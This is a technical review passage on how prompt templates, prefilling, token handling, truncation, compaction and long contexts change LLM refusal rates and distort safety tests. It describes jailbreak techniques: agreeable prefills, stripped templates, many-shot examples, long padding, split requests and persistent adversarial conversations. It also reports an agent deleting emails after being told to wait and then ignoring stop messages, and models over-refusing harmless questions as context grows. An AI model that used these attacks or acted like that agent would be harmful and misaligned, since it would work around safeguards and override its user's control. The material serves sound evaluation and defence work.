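Software can also supply the start of the model's answer, which is known as prefilling. For mathematics problems, but not programming tasks, the paper's own test code adds a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline prefills whenever the last message in the input belongs to the model, treating that message as unfinished and continuing it. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test with 440 unsafe requests, five models answered 19 to 58 percentage points more of the requests when their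 answers were prefilled with an agreeable opening.

### Refusals with a missing or damaged template

Developers normally train chat models to refuse in the chat format, so the markers may become part of what triggers a refusal, much as canonical tokens seem to. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template from three small chat models and measured attack success on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests:

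| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

The attack success rate against Llama almost tripled without the template. Qwen did worst when only the labels for the user's and the model's turns were missing. It then answered nearly half the requests, compared with about a third when the whole template was missing. A tester whose code gets the template slightly wrong may therefore get a result further from normal than one who forgets the template.

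*SORRY-Bench* includes a similar comparison with older and mostly larger models. Without the template's markers, Llama-2-7b answered 44% of the unsafe requests instead of 14%, Llama-2-70b 28% instead of 12%, and Gemma-7b 26% instead of 18%. The two Llama 3 models hardly changed. However, Budathoki and colleagues found that the rate for a later model, Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 26.7% to 35.2% on SORRY-Bench without the template. Its small size may be the reason, but one model's robustness is still weak evidence that a later model from the same developer will be robust.

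Budathoki and colleagues also found that training on harmless material can weaken refusals, and that the template affects how much. They trained the same three models to imitate larger ones on ordinary instructions. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when the training used the chat template, but only to 19.2% when it used plain text. They suggest that refusals depend on the markers, so harmless training in the same format overwrites the refusals. Measurements of Gemma's activations fit this account. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts barely changed after plain-text training (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means no change) but changed substantially after chat-format training (0.53).

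Llama fits this pattern less well. Plain-text training left its refusal direction nearly intact, at 0.97, but the success rate of attacks against it on HarmBench still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, so something besides that direction must have changed.

One possible defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests regardless of format. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) presents each harmful request without the template, with part of it and with all of it, and trains only on answers that refuse in all three cases.

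The official template is not always the best one for other tasks. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model got it wrong 95% of the time with its chat template, 100% in a question-and-answer layout and never in a simpler layout. The 1,000 runs of each format used temperature 0, where repeated runs should be nearly identical, so the result is evidence about only one question, but it does show that a change of layout can completely reverse an answer.

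### A start token too many

Many models expect a special token at the start of the input. The template often includes this token, and the tokeniser often adds it too. If a program applies the template to produce text and then tokenises that text with the usual settings, the model receives two start tokens. irvingjr reported this happening with a few lines of ordinary code in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face's guide advises developers to apply the template and tokenise in one step, or to switch off the tokeniser's automatic special tokens.

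*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) found the same mistake in researchers' published code for Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model is following instructions planted in its input. The extra token shifted every later token by one position, so the code measured the model's attention to the wrong stretch of text. Qwen2 was unaffected because its template contains no start token.

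The right number of start tokens depends on how the developer trained the model. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models follow no consistent convention. It compares otherwise similar models trained with and without a start token and finds little difference, for example 59.13% against 59.03% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The choice seems harmless, but an input that departs from it is unlike anything in the model's training. The effect of a duplicate start token on refusals is less clear. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, removing the start and end markers raised attack success by 4 to 15 percentage points, so such tokens can matter.

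### Default system prompts

*SORRY-Bench* tested five models with and without a system prompt. A prompt that emphasised both safety and helpfulness lowered the share of unsafe requests they answered by 8 to 16 percentage points. A prompt that emphasised only helpfulness lowered it by 2 to 11 points, with Llama-3-8b falling from 22% to 11%. Even a bland default system prompt such as Dream's may therefore change a result.

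Differences in system prompts complicate comparisons between models. In *SORRY-Bench*'s ranking of 56 models, most had no system prompt, but the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen models were told that they were helpful assistants. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gave Llama and Qwen a system prompt that asked for safe and honest answers, but gave Gemma none because its template has no system role. If Gemma gave more harmful answers in that experiment, the missing prompt could be part of the reason.

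A lower attack success rate also does not mean that a system prompt has made the model better at recognising harm. The model may just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

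$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The first quantity, d′, is high when the model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. The second, c, measures the model's general reluctance to refuse, so a model with a lower c refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.302 when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests and 0.553 when it told the model to answer directly, and all 13 models had a higher c in the second case. The differences in d′ were small and varied from model to model. More precise instructions, with a rule for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but had no significant effect on d′.

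For example, with d′ held at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A tester who sends only harmful requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones.

These results are more reliable for open models than for the most advanced ones. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used in this analysis. A person checked 105 of these models' answers, and the automatic labels matched the person's labels on 69% of them.

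A tester's system prompt can also remove an existing one. When a request gives Nanbeige4.2-3B access to tools, its template adds a system prompt that the developers used in training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that any system message from the caller replaces this prompt instead of extending it. A tester who added a one-sentence system message about safety would delete the developers' instructions without any notice in the output.

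### Special tokens typed as ordinary text

A user's message may contain the characters that spell a special token, for instance because the user pasted in a log from another chat. Willison (2024) shows that, by default, Hugging Face's software converts the typed marker for the model's turn in Phi-3-mini into the real control token, number 32001. An option that Hugging Face added in August 2023 makes the software split the marker into six ordinary tokens instead. OpenAI's library tiktoken raises an error on such text unless the developer has chosen one of these two treatments.

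The two versions decode to identical text, so a saved transcript does not show which one the model read. The model can interpret them differently, because a real control token may end the user's turn and make the rest of the message look as if it came from someone else. Willison expected Hugging Face's template function to treat user text safely but wanted confirmation. A tester can check a particular system by looking at the token IDs.

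### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same text. The letter "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions look the same on screen, but in UTF-8, the usual encoding, the first takes two bytes and the second takes three. A tokeniser that works on bytes will normally give them different tokens.

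Normalisation converts variants of the same character into one form. A mild version called NFC joins letters to their accents where it can. A stronger one, NFKC, also replaces characters defined in Unicode as variants of others, such as the full-width letters in some East Asian text. This can change the meaning, for example by turning "10²" into "102".

Qwen's tokeniser first normalises text to NFC, while GPT-2's does not normalise it. Two prompts that differ only in how they encode an accent therefore become the same tokens for Qwen but different tokens for GPT-2. A tester who counts them as two attempts on Qwen has repeated the same input. Spreadsheets, web forms and cleaning scripts may also normalise text, so a set of prompts can change between two laboratories without looking any different. If the model's tokeniser does not undo these changes, they amount to a mild, accidental retokenisation.

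### Under-trained tokens

Some tokens in the vocabulary barely occur in the model's training text, so the model has little chance to learn what they mean. This can happen because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. Researchers call these under-trained tokens or glitch tokens, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists erratic, incoherent and policy-violating answers among their effects.

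In 2024, Land and Bartolo showed how to look for such tokens in the model's own weights. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokeniser design, followed their approach by adding dummy tokens that never appeared in training and averaging their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The model has probably learned little about real tokens whose embeddings lie close to this average. Another group examined 182,517 tokens across seven models in 2024 for unusual clusters of embeddings. A later method, GlitchMiner, searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

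The tokeniser's design affects how many under-trained tokens there are. *MUTANT* compared two vocabularies that shared their first 90% of entries. The one that filled the remainder with multi-word phrases produced far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that filled it with more word fragments. For existing models, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the troublesome token differently, without changing the model's weights.

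Chat markers can be under-trained too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat markers had random embeddings that stayed unchanged throughout pretraining. The smaller model coped when the markers came into use, but training of the larger one became unstable. The developers solved this by starting each marker at the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell it, then letting the new embeddings adapt for 100 steps. A base model given a chat template may therefore not have learned what the markers mean.

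Swapping a model's tokeniser carries a related risk, because the new tokens need embeddings that the model never learned. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token with no visible effect in one model can disrupt another model's output after being transferred to it.

A strange or unsafe answer may come from one odd token in the prompt. Red teamers can check for this with little effort by rewording that part of the prompt and running it again.

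### What happens when the input is too long

If a model has a window of 8,192 tokens and a tester reserves 1,024 of them for the answer, 7,168 are left for the input. A system prompt of 600 tokens and a conversation of 9,000 add up to 9,600, which is 2,432 tokens too long.

| What the software does | What goes | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the request | nothing | nothing; the tester gets an error |
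| Cuts from the front | the whole system prompt and the oldest 1,832 tokens of conversation | the newest 7,168 tokens of conversation |
| Protects the system prompt, then cuts the oldest messages | the oldest 2,432 tokens of conversation | the system prompt and the newest 6,568 tokens |
| Cuts from the back | the newest 2,432 tokens of conversation | the system prompt and the oldest 6,568 tokens |

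If the developer's safety instructions are in the system prompt, cutting from the front removes all of them, so the tester is attacking a model without them. Cutting from the back probably removes the harmful request, along with the marker that opens the model's turn. The answer may then look like a refusal or a harmless change of subject, even though the model never received the request. Software that drops whole messages will usually remove somewhat more than 2,432 tokens, because a cut of that length rarely ends between two messages.

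When a prompt exceeds the context length, an error is the safest outcome for a tester. The llama.cpp server returns one if its sliding window is off, as its tests in Debian's *test_ctx_shift.py* show. But when streaming an answer, older versions returned a success status and put the error message in the body of the reply. A script that checked only the status code could have saved the error as an answer, and a judge would have marked it harmless. llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* changed this behaviour to match other inference engines.

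Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, shortens input that exceeds the context window without reporting an error. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on the program, explains that Ollama drops the oldest messages until the rest fits, keeping system messages where it can. It records the cut only in a detailed log that is off by default. In 2025, giocomai, a user of an R package built on Ollama, posted a log line from an earlier version of Ollama in *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*. It showed a prompt cut from 8,923 tokens to 2,048. More than three quarters of the input was lost, and the only outward sign was an answer that did not fit the question.

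That limit of 2,048 tokens was Ollama's default at the time, regardless of how much the model could handle. The default now depends on the computer's graphics memory. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for 24 to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that, while models in Ollama's cloud get their full window. Two testers with the same model, prompts and version of Ollama can get different results because one has more graphics memory.

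Other programs have their own defaults. The llama.cpp server takes the window size from the model, according to Debian's manual page. According to Docker's *Configuration options*, Docker Model Runner sets the window to 4,096 tokens when it uses the llama.cpp engine and to the model's full trained window when it uses vLLM. If code switches on truncation in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the library normally cuts from the end of the text, again without an error.

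An input that fits in the context window can still lose its beginning while the model is answering, because some software discards earlier tokens to make room for more output. In the llama.cpp code of *server : remove self-extend features*, the server protects a set number of tokens at the start and discards the older half of the rest. By default, it protects none. With an 8,192-token window, a 600-token system prompt and 7,000 tokens of conversation, the window fills up after 592 tokens of the answer. The server then drops roughly 4,096 tokens, including the entire system prompt. The prompt may still have some influence, because the server keeps its earlier calculations for the remaining tokens, and those took the prompt into account.

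A separate safety filter may have a different tokeniser or a shorter window than the model it protects, so the two do not always read the same input.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools, often fill their context window. Many then have a model summarise the older part of the history and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. This preserves more than plain truncation does, but the summary can easily leave out a short instruction from the start of the task.

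Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but they didn't work, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

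The explanation comes from Yue and is probably incomplete. Compaction could have removed the first instruction, but it does not explain why the agent ignored new ones. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also told another user that part of the cause was still unclear.

Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the same workflow had run without trouble for weeks in a smaller test inbox. According to Yue, the problem never appeared there because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Likewise, a red team that tests an agent only on short tasks never finds out which instructions remain after the first summary.

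## Does a longer context weaken refusals?

A long input can change how a model behaves even when it fits in the context window and the software doesn't cut any of it. In most published tests, models refuse less reliably as the input grows, but some refuse more and others barely change.

Researchers have proposed two explanations. The model may learn from the content of a long input, especially examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions, or length itself may weaken refusals, whatever the text is about. The difference matters for defence because a developer can look for harmful examples in a prompt, but a long harmless document looks like ordinary use.

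### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. For instance, a model given a few English words with their French translations will translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it usually improves with more examples.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same ability can weaken refusals. Each prompt contained a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answered a series of harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wanted answered. Context windows were too short for this until 2023, when the longest grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still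 rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test that used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

To describe how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured −log P, which falls as the probability P of a particular harmful answer rises. Averaged over many requests, the measure followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

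$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

C sets the starting point, so a high C means that a harmful answer is still very unlikely after a few examples. The exponent α describes how fast the model learns from the examples. K is a floor that the measure can't go below, however many examples there are. If K is zero, doubling the number of examples always divides the measure by 2^α.

Suppose that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0 (invented numbers), and that the harmful answer is a single word:

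| Examples | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The measure halves each time the number of examples quadruples, while the probability rises from near zero to more than half. A tester who sampled a few dozen answers after one example would see only refusals, although the trend had already begun. A developer can detect the trend earlier from log-probabilities and use them to forecast how many examples an attack would need.

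The law describes P, the probability of one particular answer, so it does not directly describe the attack success rate. A model that is certain to comply may still give any one wording of a long answer a tiny probability.

Ordinary in-context learning followed the same kind of curve. On six tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, the correct answer also became more likely as a power law in the number of examples. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the two effects share a mechanism, although different processes can follow similar curves. If they do share one, preventing a model from learning harmful behaviour from examples may also damage its ability to learn useful tasks from them. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the larger, more capable models had a higher α, so they learned the harmful pattern more quickly.

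*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a study of models that also accept images, describes the process as weighing evidence. Safety training gives the model a strong initial preference for safe answers, and each harmful example adds some evidence against it. These contributions add up on a log-odds scale, so enough examples can outweigh any fixed preference. If every example added the same amount, −log P would eventually fall exponentially, which is faster than any power law. The two accounts therefore predict the same direction of effect but different curves.

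### Why more safety training only delayed the effect

Anil and colleagues tested whether safety training aimed directly at the problem would fix it. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples. In another, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a second model scores them. Both methods raised C and left α almost unchanged.

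The formula shows what that means. With K at zero, the number of examples needed to bring the measure down to some value m is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{m}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples n. In the invented example, training that raises C from 10 to 20 increases the number of examples needed for a 54% probability from 256 to 1,024. That may be enough to protect a model whose context window is too short to hold 1,024 examples, but a million-token window can hold that many even if each is almost 1,000 tokens long.

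The researchers tested the specially trained models with at most about 30 examples, so they extrapolated their conclusion about very long prompts. They say a lasting defence would have to lower α or raise K.

Changing the prompt worked better than training. On Claude 2.0, with 205 examples and requests involving deception, the attack success rate was 61%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the incoming prompt lowered it to 2%, while placing examples of refusals in front of the prompt only lowered it to 54%. The researchers left the warning's effect on harmless prompts to later work. This is a serious gap, because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that safety instructions in system prompts mostly make models refuse more of everything.

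### Many examples and later models

Harmful examples still affect later models, but by very different amounts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates for the request alone, with many harmful examples, and with long harmless text on a related topic. The harmless text condition is relevant to the second explanation.

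| Model | Request alone | Many harmful examples | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% | 29% |

Harmful examples roughly doubled the rate for Llama and Gemini, made no real difference for Qwen and cut Mistral's rate by more than three quarters. So a smooth law that held for five models in 2024 is a poor guide to whether a particular later model is vulnerable.

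In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the end of the prompt. With one example, the activations lay among those of ordinary harmful prompts, which the models refuse. They moved closer to those of harmless prompts with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 examples they were entirely on the harmless side. Wolf and colleagues found a similar effect with unusual tokenisations.

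Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples has nearly the same effect on the activations as briefly training the model on them. If Z(x) stands for the activations on request x, their approximation for N examples is

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, η is the size of the training step, and 𝓛ᵢ is the loss on the harmful answer in example i. Each term in the sum is the shift that a small training step on one example would cause. The formula gives the direction of the drift, but because it divides the sum by N, it does not explain why more examples move the activations further unless η grows with the number of examples.

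This account suggests a defence of adding one example of a refusal after the user's request, which should push the activations back. Chen and colleagues report that this substantially reduced attack success on open models and on hosted ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the models kept their general abilities. Refusal examples had done little to protect Claude 2.0, but those examples came before the attack. An example next to the answer may have more influence than one followed by 205 harmful examples.

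### When the long text is harmless

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether the examples need to be harmful. They filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of different material and ended each prompt with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. The main tests used open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

The researchers first compared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, each set filling the whole 128,000 tokens. The success rate followed the number of tokens more closely than the number of examples, which it should have followed if the models were learning from each example. The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, and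 on the Llama 3.1 models, meaningless filler had more effect than harmful examples.

However, these comparisons all used an instruction that told the model to play a malicious role. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt came close to its maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened refusals mainly when combined with another attack.

The success rate also did not rise steadily with length. With the malicious instruction and question-and-answer examples, it first peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompts grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A tester who compared only 1,000 tokens with a mid-range length could conclude that long prompts make a model safer.

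Safety training may explain why harmless examples had so much effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fit the learning explanation: harmful examples raised the success rate, while the model largely resisted harmless ones. In the instruction-tuned version, harmful examples were less effective and harmless ones more effective. Kim and colleagues mention that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot prompts. That training may have made the model more resistant to harmful examples without preparing it for long prompts in general, though comparing two versions of one model cannot settle this.

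Shah and colleagues also found that long harmless text can weaken refusals, even without a malicious role. The attack success rate (last column of the table) more than doubled for Llama and rose by 19 percentage points for Qwen. For Gemini it rose by 6 points, or about five of the 80 requests. Mistral refused less often with long text but did not give harmful answers more often, so it had probably become worse at the tasks. A study that counted only refusals would have reported a loss of safety for Mistral.

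Length cannot be the only cause in these results either. Text unrelated to the request had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B than text of the same length on the same topic. This seems to conflict with the finding that meaningless filler works, though the two experiments used different instructions and different filler (web-page code in one, imitation Latin in the other). The success rate also varied with the position of the request in the prompt, so giving only the context length, such as "20,000 tokens", does not fully describe a test.

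### Agents that refuse more and agents that refuse less

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that a longer context can make refusals more or less frequent. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives a model simulated tools, such as a search engine and a social media account, and harmful tasks that take several steps. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the table, the padding is a stream of random tokens placed after the task.

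| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rise from about 5% to about 40% | falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fall from about 80% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dip slightly, then jump near the model's limit | falls by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | stay very high, up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

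The paper gives two different figures for Grok's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of padding. The figure in the abstract is about 10%, but the main text describes the rate as half the original, which would be about 40%. The rate falls in both accounts, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

As Grok's refusals fell, its performance collapsed on harmful and harmless tasks alike between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. It was achieving almost nothing, so it did not become more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose, but it was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, and the model's performance had continued to fall, so the rise does not show that the model became more careful. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals.

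Evidence from harmless questions supports that suspicion. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models with questions that contain a false assumption, which a good answer would correct. Claude Haiku declined none of these questions when the context was 2,000 tokens long and 89.6% of them at 128,000. Sonnet 5's rate reached 78.8% by 512,000 tokens. A judge that counts refusals would score these models as increasingly safe, even though they were declining more harmless questions.

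The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, somewhat worse with encyclopedia articles on a related subject, worse again with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok performed better when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the models' output. The study did not test padding made of code or tool output, which fill most of a real agent's context window.

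The exact amount of padding is also uncertain. The researchers drew the random tokens from an OpenAI vocabulary and adjusted the count only for DeepSeek, so "200,000 tokens" of padding may have been a different number under Grok's own tokeniser. They also reached three of the four models through OpenRouter, and could not tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a host's safety filter.

Some refusals came only after the agent had started work. An agent might, for example, run a harmful search and then decline to publish the result. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. A benchmark that records only whether the agent refused will count them the same as immediate refusals.

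### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In the experiments described so far, the prompt states the harmful request in a plain sentence. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied requests that a model can recognise only by combining information from several places. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and presented each in four ways. One stated the request in full. The other three split it into pieces that the model had to combine through increasingly difficult reasoning. They presented the pieces either alone or spread through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

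A judge model compared each answer with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5. An answer counted as unsafe only if it received a 5, for fully carrying out the request. In the table, "inferred" is the average of the three divided versions:

| Share of safe answers | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
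|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the difference between stated and inferred requests appears before any text is added. Dividing the request lowers the average share of safe answers from 100% to 55%. The first 16,000 tokens of book text lower it by another 12 percentage points, and the next 48,000 by only about one. The models differ widely, though. GPT-oss-120b loses more than half of its safe answers as the text grows, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changes, and Qwen gives more safe answers with added text than without.

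A longer context can affect the results of such a test in two opposite ways. The model may be less likely to notice that the combined request is harmful, which lowers its safety score. It may also fail to find or combine the pieces, and the resulting answer counts as safe because it is useless to an attacker. A model may therefore appear safer only because it is worse at understanding long contexts.

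To separate failures of retrieval from failures of refusal, Fu and colleagues built harmless versions of the tasks in the same way and tested whether three of the models could work out the request. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 95% to 100% of the divided tasks, even at 64,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-oss-20b solved every harmless task of the hardest kind, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful ones were safe. The main failure in these three models is therefore in refusing, and failed retrieval explains little. Qwen was not tested this way, so its higher score with added text could reflect either better judgement or poorer reading. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the harmless set had only about twenty tasks of each kind.

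Even with the pieces kept together, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe answers fell from 92% in 1,000 tokens of text to 79% in 16,000, so the distance between the pieces is not the whole explanation either.

These figures look better than they would on a stricter test, because an answer that contains prohibited material but does not quite fulfil the request receives a 4 and counts as safe. The figures may also overstate the harm. The pieces could already include technical details, so some of the unsafe answers may have told the attacker little that was not in the prompt.

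A system prompt that asked models to consider the possible harm of the combined information helped a great deal, as did more reasoning effort. The system prompt raised the share of safe answers from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Complete refusals of harmless but sensitive questions also rose, from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1. Extra safety training had a worse trade-off for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The better of two methods raised safe answers on divided requests from 34% to 82%, but also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 1.6% to 41.2%.

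### Long conversations

In a long conversation, unlike a long document, the user can respond to each refusal. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, automated such conversations by having a second copy of the model play a user who keeps pursuing a harmful aim. They used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons, and used Llama Guard to judge every reply.

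For conversations of up to six replies, they explored every branch of a tree in which each side produced two alternatives at each turn. For longer ones they followed 2,500 separate conversations per model and request, each with 51 replies. The paper calls the final points "depth 11" and "depth 101" because it counts the messages of both sides. The table gives the share of safe replies at three points:

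| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happens within the first six replies, when the conversation is still short compared with those in the other experiments. This suggests that the user's persistence matters more than the number of tokens. The figures also understate how many conversations contain an unsafe reply at some point. If 15% of Gemma's final replies are safe, at least 85% of those conversations contain an unsafe reply.

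Later in the conversations, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, but the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions remain in the context and make further concessions more likely. The model's own unsafe replies may act like the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt. But a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still push towards the same goal, and the study had no comparison group with an equally long, friendly conversation before the harmful request. The study also used only two opening requests and one automatic judge, which is a narrow basis for conclusions, particularly about medical advice, where people disagree about what a model should refuse.

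Training on whole conversations can help a model stay safe over several turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that answered a single request safely but drifted into unsafe advice when the same aim was spread over four turns. After training on dialogues of up to ten turns, the model continued to withhold the harmful details. The method also improved safety across five benchmarks, and performance on single requests remained strong.

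Another safeguard monitors the conversation as a whole. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a running record of how far the subject has drifted, what the model has already disclosed and whether its refusals are weakening. A test of such a system measures whether it raises an alarm and after how many turns. Applying an ordinary safety classifier to the whole transcript is less promising, because *LongGuard* (2026) found that classifiers miss more unsafe content in longer inputs.

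### What a short test can show about long use

A failure in a short test is worrying on its own, but a pass is much less informative because the test only measures behaviour in short exchanges. In Fu and colleagues' study, all 15 models answered short, plainly stated requests safely 100% of the time, so that test did not distinguish between them. Their scores ranged from 6% to 78% when they had to infer the request from 64,000 tokens of text.

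Testers cannot reliably fill the gap by extrapolating. They can use the power law to forecast from short prompts to long ones when harmful examples cause the effect and the curve is smooth. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the success rate fell and then rose again, so a forecast based on the falling part would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

The alternative is to test at the lengths that people will actually use, with comparisons that separate the possible causes:

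| Keep the length the same and compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| harmful examples with harmless text | the model learns from the examples |
| a harmful task with a similar harmless one | the model is refusing, and has not merely lost the ability to do the task |
| a persistent user with a friendly one | pressure weakens refusals, apart from length |
| filler on the topic with unrelated filler | the content of the filler matters as well as its length |

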